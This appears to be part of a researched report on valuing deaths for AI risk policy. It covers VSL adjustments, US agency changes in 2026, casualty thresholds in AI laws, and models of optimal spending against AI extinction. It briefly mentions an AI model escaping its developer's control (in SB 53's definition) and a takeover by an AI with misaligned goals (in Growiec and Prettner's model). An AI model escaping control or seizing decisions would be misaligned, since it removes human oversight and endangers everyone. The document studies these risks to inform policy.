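An analyst who has chosen a VSL must still decide whether to apply it equally to every death. One alternative is to value each remaining year of life. Suppose $14.2 million is right for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. At a discount rate of 3%, those 40 years have a present value of about 23 years, so each discounted year is worth about $614,000. The death of an 80-year-old with nine years left would then be valued at $4.8 million, and that of a 10-year-old with 70 years left at $17.9 million.

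The other common adjustment is for national income:

VSL in country B = VSL in country A × (income in B ÷ income in A)^ε

The exponent ε is the income elasticity, which measures how strongly the VSL responds to income. If ε is 1, the VSL is proportional to income. A higher ε lowers the VSL in poor countries further, and the argument for using one is that people close to subsistence have little money to spare for safety.

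The table applies these choices to an AI-assisted outbreak that kills 100,000 people. The outbreak and the ages are illustrative.

| How the analyst values the deaths | Value per death | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One value for everyone | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion |
| By life-years, all victims aged 10 | $17.9 million | $1.79 trillion |
| By life-years, all victims aged 80 | $4.8 million | $480 billion |
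| By income, in a country with a tenth of US income, ε = 1 | $1.42 million | $142 billion |
| The same country, ε = 1.5 | $0.45 million | $45 billion |

For the same number of deaths, the highest total is 40 times the lowest. Disputes about how to estimate the value of a statistical life from wages all make less difference than this.

Injuries are usually valued at a fraction of the VSL. American transport analysts use 0.3% for a minor injury, 10.5% for a serious one and 59.3% for a critical one. With a VSL of $14.2 million, those come to about $43,000, $1.5 million and $8.4 million. In a disaster that leaves many survivors badly hurt, such as an attack on a chemical plant, the total for injuries can therefore exceed the total for deaths.

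### Deaths in poor countries

In 1995, economists writing for the United Nations climate panel valued deaths in rich countries at more than ten times deaths in the poorest ones. Delegates from several developing countries protested, and the same dispute has recurred whenever economists have added up deaths across the world.

Defenders of the lower values point out that the VSL is supposed to reflect what people would choose for themselves. At the American value, a 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk is worth $142, which is 7% of the income of a person who lives on $2,000 a year. Most people with that income would rather spend the money on food, medicine or school. A government that applied the American value would make its citizens buy far more road safety than they want and leave them less money for things they need more.

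Critics of using a lower value of a statistical life for poorer people reply that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so a low figure is evidence of poverty and not of a weaker wish to live. Using lower values is also troubling when one group creates a risk and another bears it, because a company choosing where to test a dangerous system would find it cheapest to do so where people are poorest.

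The formula for the VSL supports the critics' first point. Suppose relative risk aversion is 1, so that an extra dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the wealth. If both people value staying alive equally, the poorer one has a tenth of the VSL, entirely because a dollar matters more to them. Some economists correct for this with equity weights, which multiply each person's losses by how much a dollar matters to them. With these weights, the $1.42 million in the fourth row of the table becomes $14.2 million again.

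Governments already ignore income when they value lives within their own borders. American agencies, for example, use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor citizens, although the wage studies behind it suggest that richer people would pay more to reduce their risk of death.

Whether to use a local value of a statistical life depends on who pays for safety. A local value is a sensible guide for a health ministry that spends its own citizens' taxes on their safety, but a poor guide to the harm that an AI developer in a rich country does to people abroad, who neither chose the risk nor pay to reduce it. For a global AI disaster, a common value or equity weights are easier to defend.

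### The American changes of 2026

After decades of putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped in January 2026. The change came with a rule on emissions from new combustion turbines. In its analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected especially to single best estimates and to using one national average benefit for each ton of pollution, because a ton does more harm near a city than in a desert. It also doubted the estimated effects of pollution below the legal limits. The agency plans to keep counting tons of emissions, but not to value them again until it is confident enough to do so.

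EPA estimated that the turbine rule would save companies $34 million to $87 million between 2025 and 2032, at a 3% discount rate, but gave the change in pollution only in tons. *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* (Reilly, 2026) reports that the stricter version proposed in 2024 had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million.

Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had published ranges and alternative assumptions for decades, and that outside scientific panels had repeatedly approved its methods. Hubbell once led the EPA team responsible for such estimates. They add that compliance costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still reports them in dollars. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, argues that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. Her example is the 2024 standard for fine particles, which EPA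 expected to cost about $590 million in 2032 and to bring over $22 billion in benefits, including at least 2,000 deaths avoided. EPA would have to have overestimated the benefits by a factor of more than 37 for the costs to exceed them.

Michigan Public's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports that an EPA spokeswoman told NPR the agency still considers health effects. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, thinks the law lets the agency consider them without assigning dollar values, although he accepts that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis needs those values. The stakes are large. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated the air-quality and health cost of repealing vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion.

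EPA's objection to national averages is fair, but a wide range would address it better than no dollar value at all. Most of EPA's doubts also concern how pollution affects health, which analysts must settle before they apply any VSL. The Department of Transportation has kept its own VSL. Estimates of how many deaths a rule would prevent are much weaker for AI than for soot, because nobody has decades of data on how a safety test changes the number of deaths from AI-assisted attacks. A regulator that followed EPA's approach would report an AI safety rule's cost to developers in dollars but put no dollar value on the lives it might save.

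CPSC made a smaller change in February, when it withdrew its 2024 guidance and went back to a single value for all ages. The guidance had valued the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. CPSC's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) had argued that, as an independent agency, it did not have to follow the White House guidelines on the VSL. CPSC rejected that view when it withdrew the guidance.

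It had good reasons to doubt the number. The doubling relied on four surveys, two of them from outside the United States, and they asked about deaths from illness, while CPSC deals with dangerous products. Robinson, who co-wrote the research behind the doubling, had warned the agency that the size of the difference was uncertain. The rule also halved the value of a person's safety on their 18th birthday. Counting life-years comes close to supporting the doubling only if the analyst doesn't discount future years. Saving the 10-year-old in the earlier example is worth 26% more than saving the 40-year-old at a 3% discount rate, and 75% more with no discounting.

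CPSC also warned that higher values for children could lead to lower ones for the old. In 2003, EPA tried a lower value for people over 65, a "senior discount", and the public outcry has kept American agencies away from the idea ever since. They usually use one value for everyone, as in the first row of the table, for political reasons as much as economic ones.

### Deaths and dollars in AI rules

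Lawmakers have written another kind of exchange rate between casualties and money into AI rules, usually without discussing the VSL. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty.

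New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended wording in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* matches California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois passed a similar act in July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

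Developers have set much higher thresholds of their own. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used almost the same thresholds for "severe harm", but counted grave injuries as well as deaths.

| Rule | Casualties | Money | Implied rate per casualty |
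|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Anthropic (2023) and OpenAI (2025) | thousands | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $20 million to $450 million |

The last row ranges from $200 billion for 9,000 casualties to $900 billion for 2,000. The rate in the state laws is close to the official $14.2 million mostly by luck. An earlier version of SB 53, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, paired the same $1 billion with a threshold of more than 100 casualties. Cutting the number to 50 doubled the implied rate from $10 million to $20 million, but lawmakers could have made that change just to cover smaller incidents, without deciding that a life was worth twice as much.

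The laws also treat deaths and serious injuries alike. At the transport department's rates, 51 deaths are worth $724 million and 51 serious injuries about $76 million, yet either meets the casualty threshold. The laws test casualties and property damage separately rather than adding them together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, although its total at the official VSL is almost $1.5 billion.

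The money test also leaves out much of the economic loss. Both laws count damage to tangible and intangible property but exclude falls in the value of shares. Sales lost during an outage are probably not property damage either, so the payment-system attack that Lloyd's modelled could cut output by trillions of dollars while causing far less property damage.

A threshold determines which risks a developer must assess and which incidents it must report, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. For that purpose, a round number that people can check quickly is better than an accurate valuation. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeated one. These maximums are a small fraction of the VSL for a single death, which confirms that lawmakers were not charging for the harm itself.

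## Why the value of a statistical life fails when many people may die

About 340 million people live in the United States. At the official value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, their lives are worth about $4,800 trillion in total, or about 160 times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay or receive such a sum. Martin and Pindyck used a lower VSL and got about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of all US output over 40 years.

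Multiplying the $14.2 million by a whole population applies a price for small risks to certain death. It assumes that someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying would pay 100,000 times as much to avoid certain death, but hardly anyone has $14.2 million. *Calculating the economic value of non-marginal mortality risk reductions* makes the same criticism of public-health studies, which typically multiply the expected fall in deaths by the VSL, however large the change in risk.

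### Payment and compensation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows where the VSL stops working. Suppose a person has lifetime wealth w, including all future earnings. Their welfare is ln(w ÷ s) if they live and zero if they die. Here ln is the natural logarithm, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 1, and s is the wealth at which life would be no better than death.

For tiny risks, the VSL formula u(w) ÷ u′(w) then gives w × ln(w ÷ s). Martin and Pindyck report that most estimates of the VSL are between 3 and 10 times lifetime income or consumption, averaging around 7. If the VSL is 7w, ln(w ÷ s) is 7, so being alive is worth seven units of welfare. A VSL of $14.2 million then implies lifetime wealth of about $2 million.

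Willingness to pay is the share of wealth, x, that would leave the person exactly as well off safe and poorer as they were when facing a risk p:

7 + ln(1 − x) = (1 − p) × 7, so x = 1 − e^(−7p)

For willingness to accept, the person starts out safe and takes on the risk in return for a sum equal to a share y of their wealth:

(1 − p) × [7 + ln(1 + y)] = 7, so y = e^(7p ÷ (1 − p)) − 1

| Risk of death | VSL × risk, as a share of wealth | Most the person would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
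|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 70% | 50% | 118% |
| 50% | 350% | 97% | about 110,000% |
| Certain death | 700% | 99.9% | no limit |

Up to a risk of death of about 1%, all three methods give nearly the same answer. At 10%, the person would pay $1 million to remove the risk but would want $2.4 million to accept it, while multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life gives $1.4 million. At higher risks, the amount the person would pay levels off because they run out of money, and the compensation they would want rises steeply because money is worth little to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

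The model uses a low value for risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 2 and the VSL is still seven times wealth, welfare can never rise above eight units, however rich the person becomes. The person now has seven units for certain, so no sum of money could compensate them for a risk of death greater than one in eight.

The VSL can still be a good guide to the value of removing a small chance of a huge disaster. If there were a 1% chance that an AI system would kill every American, the VSL would value removing that risk at 1% of $4,800 trillion, or $48 trillion. The model estimates that Americans would pay almost the same amount, $47 trillion. The error comes from treating $4,800 trillion as the cost of the disaster itself.

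The relevant quantity is therefore each person's chance of dying, not the number of deaths. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, cites an early projection that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to control the virus. Hammitt values each death at $10 million, which gives a total of $22 trillion, about a year's US output at the time. But the average risk was 0.7% per person, so the model would lower the total by only about 2%.

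Whether to use willingness to pay or required compensation depends on who has the right to decide. If the public has a right to safety, a developer that wants to impose a 10% risk of death on every American owes them compensation, about $810 trillion in the model. If the developer has a right to go ahead, the relevant figure is what the public would pay to stop it, about $350 trillion. At a 1% risk the two figures are close, at $51 trillion and $47 trillion. For large risks, an analyst who reports only willingness to pay is in effect assuming that the developer has the right to go ahead.

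### Does the VSL overstate or understate large risks?

Hammitt finds that the VSL overstates the value of large reductions in risk. He considers a person with $60,000 to spend, a VSL of $10 million and a 1% chance of dying within a year. This person would pay $992 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, or $9.9 million per statistical life. That rate drops to $9.2 million for a reduction of 1 in 1,000 and to $4.9 million for 1 in 100, because the person would then be paying $48,600 of their $60,000.

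The rate falls faster than in the table above because the person pays out of roughly a year's income, and the VSL is 167 times that income but only seven times lifetime wealth. Replacing 7 with 167 in the payment formula gives 81% for a 1% risk, which matches Hammitt's result. The VSL therefore fails faster the less people can draw on their savings and future earnings. They can draw on both for a single emergency, but for a risk that returns every year they can pay little more than their income allows.

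Hammitt himself finds it implausible that someone would pay $48,000, since American households with about that income spend $54,000 a year on everything. He suggests that people may set aside a limited part of their budget for safety and be reluctant to exceed it, or that the model may be right and people would give up nearly everything. He cites a survey in which people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments. On average, they valued a better chance of a cure five times as much as an equal improvement in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy. That supports the second explanation, though answers about an imagined illness are weak evidence of what people would pay.

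Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, found that payment also rises more slowly than risk for society as a whole. They estimated that it would be worth giving up 28% of one year's consumption to avoid a death rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid one of 0.81%. The risk is 84% higher in the second case, but the payment is only 46% higher. (Jones later made a similar calculation for extinction from AI.)

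In the 2019 version of their paper, Martin and Pindyck expected people to pay "much more than the VSL" to avoid certain or very likely death, which appears to conflict with Hammitt's result. Few people could pay that much, because the VSL is already several times their lifetime earnings. But the statement is true of the compensation people would require to accept such a risk, which rises above the VSL and has no upper limit. Read that way, it is compatible with Hammitt's result, which concerns payment.

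In the 2020 version, Martin and Pindyck say only that people "might" pay more. In a footnote, they also cite a study of health spending that suggests the opposite. The study estimated the VSL at $8.4 million but the "gunpoint" value, the most a person would pay to avoid certain death, at only $447,000.

People do pay more per unit of risk when they are already in great danger. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) repeats a well-known example from Russian roulette. A rational player should pay more to reduce the number of bullets in a six-chamber revolver from five to four than from two to one, although each change lowers the risk by one-sixth. In the model above, the player would give up 97% of their wealth in the first case and 75% in the second, because someone who will probably die has little reason to save money.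 Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect.

The effect could make people's willingness to pay for AI safety depend heavily on how pessimistic they are. By the same model, a person who puts the risk of dying in an AI disaster at 2% would pay about 7% of their wealth to lower it to 1%, while a person who puts it at 50% would pay about 13% to lower it to 49%. For ordinary risks, concern for heirs weakens the effect, because unspent money still benefits them after its owner dies. In a disaster that kills everyone, no heirs survive, so the effect applies in full.

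Asking about large risks may also make VSL surveys more reliable, since people's answers barely change with the size of a tiny risk. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking about risks of several percent, which are easier to understand, and then correcting the answers for limited budgets and the dead-anyway effect. Their method recovered the right values from simulated answers, but they did not test it on answers from real people.

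### Lost lives and lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck model both deaths and economic losses by treating each death as a fall in one person's consumption that does as much harm as the VSL implies. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and relative risk aversion is 2, that fall is 88%. A disaster that kills 5% of people at random then does as much harm as one that lowers everyone's consumption by 26%.

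The model has two kinds of disaster, which strike at random and can each happen more than once. An economic collapse permanently lowers everyone's consumption. A pandemic kills a random share of the population but does not change the survivors' consumption. Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to remove one of these threats.

In their milder case, Martin and Pindyck assumed a pandemic every 50 years on average, with an average death rate of 4%, which they took from the 1918 influenza. For economic collapses, they adapted Barro and Ursúa's data to include smaller falls, which gave one collapse every 13 years with an average loss of 12%. With a relative risk aversion of 3, society would pay about 10% of consumption to avert pandemics and 23% to avert collapses. In a harsher case, with pandemics twice as frequent, the figures are 18% and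 31%.

In the milder case, about a third of the payment to avert pandemics comes only from the threat of economic collapse. People expect they may be poorer later, when any further loss would hurt them more. Martin and Pindyck call this background risk.

Averting pandemics was worth an estimated $1 trillion or so a year to the United States in 2018, when the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Even if the VSL is only two or three times lifetime consumption, the amount worth paying to avert pandemics is still an estimated 4% to 9% of consumption.

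The result is much more sensitive to the assumed death rate. Replacing the 4% death rate in Martin and Pindyck's formula with the American rate of 0.5% from Barro and colleagues lowers the payment from about 10% of consumption to 1.4%. The worldwide rate of 2.1% gives about 5%. Even 1.4% would have been about $180 billion a year, so their conclusion that governments spend too little on preventing pandemics still holds, but their estimate of 10% or more probably doesn't.

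Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL by arguing that each person has only a small chance of dying even in a severe pandemic. That is reasonable at a death rate of 4%, but it would not justify applying the model to an AI disaster likely to kill most people. The survivors' consumption would also be very unlikely to stay the same in such a disaster.

### Why separate values cannot be added together

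If a government separately estimated the value of preventing an AI-assisted pandemic, a cyberattack on the power grid and the loss of control of an AI system, the sum of the three figures would overstate the value of preventing all of them. Martin and Pindyck (2015) proved this in *Averting Catastrophes* for disasters that are large relative to the economy.

Consumption is 1 today. Two disasters will each halve it at a later date, so it will be 0.25 if society prevents neither. With a relative risk aversion of 2, welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption.

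- If society does nothing, total welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.
- If it prevents one disaster, welfare before any payment is −1 − 2 = −3. Society would give up 40% of its consumption in both periods for this, because −3 ÷ 0.6 = −5.
- If it prevents both, welfare before any payment is −1 − 1 = −2. This is worth 60% of consumption, because −2 ÷ 0.4 = −5.

Preventing both disasters is worth only 60%, even though their separate values add up to 80%. A society that has already given up 40% of its consumption is poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts it more.

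A project can therefore pass a cost-benefit test on its own but fail it alongside others. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, either project is worthwhile by itself because its benefit is 40%. But welfare is lower if society prevents both (−4.73) than if it prevents one (−4.62), so it should prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck summarize the general rule as "benefits add but costs multiply". The welfare gains from preventing each disaster add together, but each new cost falls on people whom the earlier costs have already made poorer.

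They also applied the method to seven real threats, from a very deadly virus to earthquakes, using numbers they stress are rough. At a relative risk aversion of 2, the values of preventing each threat alone add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth 34%. The best policy is to prevent five and leave out climate change and earthquakes, even though preventing either one alone is worth slightly more than it costs. At a relative risk aversion of 4, the best policy adds climate change and drops bioterrorism and storms.

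AI was not among the seven risks, and including it would change the value of preventing the others. The risk of an AI disaster that made people poorer would raise that value, as any other background risk would. A risk of extinction would tend to lower the value of projects whose benefits come much later, because preventing a flood in 2060 is worth nothing if nobody is alive then.

### When everyone may die

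By the VSL, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is 99% as bad as one that kills everybody. Many people would say the last 1% matters far more, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The VSL can't reflect this, since it measures only what living people will give up to reduce their own risk of death.

Future people could easily account for most of the total loss. Suppose, for illustration, that without an extinction 100 million people would be born every year for the next 10,000 years. That is a trillion people, more than 100 times as many as are alive now. If an analyst discounts future lives at 2% a year, however, they count as only about 5 billion, fewer than the number now living. Discounting cuts the count by a factor of 200, and economists can't infer the right rate for unborn people from wages in dangerous jobs.

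There is also no agreement on whether a life that never begins is a loss. Martin and Pindyck write that they know of no consensus on the social value of more or fewer people. In their model, adding a constant to everyone's welfare does not change what society would pay to avert a disaster, but it can determine whether a larger population is better or worse. Economists cannot infer this constant from observable behaviour.

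The VSL also omits the loss of society itself. A roofer who accepts extra pay for dangerous work assumes that if he dies, his family will inherit the money and the shops will still be open. A VSL estimated from his wages depends on that assumption. Money is a claim on what other people make and do, so if 90% of the population died, the survivors might have plenty of it and find very little to buy. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

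There is still a reasonable case for leaving both out of a policy calculation. Governments don't count the unborn descendants of people saved by a new braking standard, so counting them only for AI would bias comparisons between AI rules and braking standards. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and what they are willing to pay can already include their concern for their grandchildren. And if an official could add any number of future lives to the benefits, almost any AI safety rule would pass a cost-benefit test, whatever it cost.

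Those arguments have weaknesses. A braking standard has little effect on whether humanity survives, so ignoring descendants matters much less there. Studies of wages in dangerous jobs also don't measure how much workers care whether humanity outlives them, so a calculation based on those studies omits that concern.

A better argument is that counting only the people alive today is often enough. On the illustrative figures above, Americans alone would pay about $47 trillion to remove a 1% risk of their own deaths. If a safety measure is worth its cost to people alive today, a government can adopt it without deciding what future people are worth. If it is not, the value of future people could change the decision, and the government would have to make an ethical judgement that the VSL cannot supply.

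## What society should pay to lower the risk of extinction from AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates what people alive today should spend to protect themselves from extinction by AI, without counting benefits to future generations. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up almost 4% of their output by limiting their activity. Many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or two at least as high as that mortality risk, so a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

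The comparison is only suggestive. Nobody chose the 4%, and Jones sees little reason to think it was the right amount. Also, the 0.3% counts people who died despite the precautions, but the value of the precautions depends on the deaths they prevented.

His other starting point is that, at $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to about 6% of output a year. The VSL is still fairly accurate for a risk of 1%. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

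### What the spending buys

In Jones's model, people divide their income y between consumption and safety spending x. After a period of T years, everyone dies with probability δ(x). Otherwise they live out the rest of their lives, which are worth V. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

where u is the welfare from consumption and β discounts the future. At the best x, one more dollar of safety spending costs exactly as much welfare in lost consumption as it brings in lower risk.

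The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that relative risk aversion is 2. Jones had no data from which to estimate α, so he tried a wide range of values.

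| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

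Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, even though he gave no weight to future generations. When he let the initial risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

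In a third of the original runs, the best spending was zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys too little safety to be worth it. Jones's approximate test is whether

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and WTP is the value of removing all of it, measured in years of output. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and people should spend nothing.

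### A problem with the units

The baseline result fails a simple check. Under the model, people should spend 15.8% of output a year for ten years, or 158% of a year's output in total. Removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's output, and spending a whole year's output removes half of that risk, a benefit worth 30% of a year's output.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. In the March 2025 draft, income and spending cover a ten-year period, but Jones sets the value of a life at 180 times a single year's consumption. In ten-year units it would be 18. (Jones's slides, dated August 2025, repeat the simulation results.)

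Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the best spending as dividing the risk by ten. The table's 8.3% then applies to an initial risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and its 15.8% applies to a risk of 10% instead of 1%. With the lower value of life, the best spending is zero for a 1% risk and for any risk up to about 2.4%. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best spending is zero in about 85% of the runs with risks up to 2%, and in about half of those with risks up to 10%.

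So the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases holds only if the risk is several percent or if spending reduces it more than Jones assumed. The first condition is plausible, since he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Smaller budgets are easier to defend. In the slides, Jones says spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, is "straightforward to justify". Over ten years that is $1 trillion. At $10 million each, American lives are worth $3,400 trillion in total, so the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Under the baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by only 0.012 points. But those assumptions may understate the effect of a smaller budget, because they make the first billion dollars hardly more productive than the thousandth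 billion, and researchers usually try their best ideas first.

Jones also has a rougher formula that allows for this. It assumes that 1% more spending always lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. In consistent units, the formula gives about $1,000 per person in total, or $34 billion a year for the United States over a decade. Actual spending is far lower. An article in the newspaper DT Next puts it at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. An extra $1 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. There is therefore a good case for spending more than now, but not for spending 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 1%.

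### How much risk to take for faster growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when people should accept a risk of extinction in return for the wealth AI might bring. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so running the AI for another year is worthwhile because the gain is 10% of consumption and the expected loss is 1% × 6 = 6%. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

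How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. At 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. At 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, with a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12% of consumption and they should never switch the AI on.

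Jones also considered an AI that poses all of its extinction risk at once. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
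| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little in the lower rows because welfare has an upper limit when relative risk aversion is above 1. When risk aversion is 2, Jones's welfare function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Ordinary growth would bring half of that 1-unit gain anyway, once future welfare is discounted, so the AI adds only half a unit. A 7.1% chance of losing all 7 units cancels that benefit.

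The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling, because extra years count for as much as the years extinction would take away. If people also discount the future less, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. But without longer lives, discounting the future less lowers it towards zero, because people have more to lose. Jones notes that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

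The choice of relative risk aversion is therefore crucial, and some evidence points to values below the usual range of 2 to 5. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari points out that the rate at which the VSL rises with income implies a value of only 0.3 to 0.8. In Jones's model, the income elasticity of the value of a year of life equals relative risk aversion plus one-sixth, and most estimates of that elasticity lie between 0.5 and 1. At such low values of risk aversion, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason not to apply an estimate based on ordinary income differences to people 55 times richer than today.

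### Giving up most of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much larger payments than Jones. They assume that AI takes over the main economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% a year to somewhere between 5% and 40%. If its goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. If its goals start out right but nobody can correct them later, everyone may die after a delay. The probability of extinction is then

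p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that nobody can correct them. If each is one-half, the total is 19%.

One way to measure what society should pay is to calculate how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk. With a relative risk aversion of 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth about 70% of consumption or more. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, it is worth 87.5%.

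With these assumptions, the future is worth about 20.8 units of welfare a year, averaged over time with later years discounted. Just over half comes from today's consumption and the rest from growth. A 10% chance of losing it lowers expected welfare by 2.08 units. Giving up a share x of consumption lowers welfare by −ln(1 − x) units, which equals 2.08 when x is 87.5%. An economy growing at 30% a year would make up for this sacrifice in about seven years, so it is less extreme than it sounds. The earlier model of one person's wealth gave 50% for the same risk because being alive was worth only 7 units in that model.

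Growiec and Prettner also looked at a much smaller danger, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. Removing it is still worth more than 10% of consumption.

These percentages are far above Jones's because Growiec and Prettner value the complete removal of a risk, without asking whether anyone can buy it. Jones looks for the best amount to spend when each dollar removes only a little risk and later dollars remove less. A hypothetical family might be willing to pay $3,000 to remove all danger from fire, yet be right to spend only $50 on smoke alarms if the alarms remove most of the danger and the next $1,000 would remove very little of the rest. Growiec and Prettner's example also has an initial risk ten times higher, and people pay forever instead of for ten years.

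According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a standard result on computer security, proved by Gordon and Loeb in 2002, is that under broad assumptions the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, and is often far less. Jones's risk formula meets those assumptions, so his baseline spending should be at most 37% of the 60% of a year's output at stake, or about 22% of a year's output. The 158% in his draft is about seven times that limit.

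Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". They may be right, but a high willingness to pay can't establish underinvestment without evidence of what more spending would achieve.

Their estimates of the risk worth taking are less reliable. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they find that people should accept AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. But their figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's work. Changing only this value to Jones's raises the limit to about 16%, while the 87.5% payment would fall only to about 80%.

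### Who would pay

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but notes that Jones does not say who should pay. A country that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents extinction protects everyone. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counts only its own citizens ignores about 96% of the lives it might save. Each country also has a reason to let others pay. Chevalier adds that if the United States restrained its own AI companies, other countries might take more risks to overtake it.

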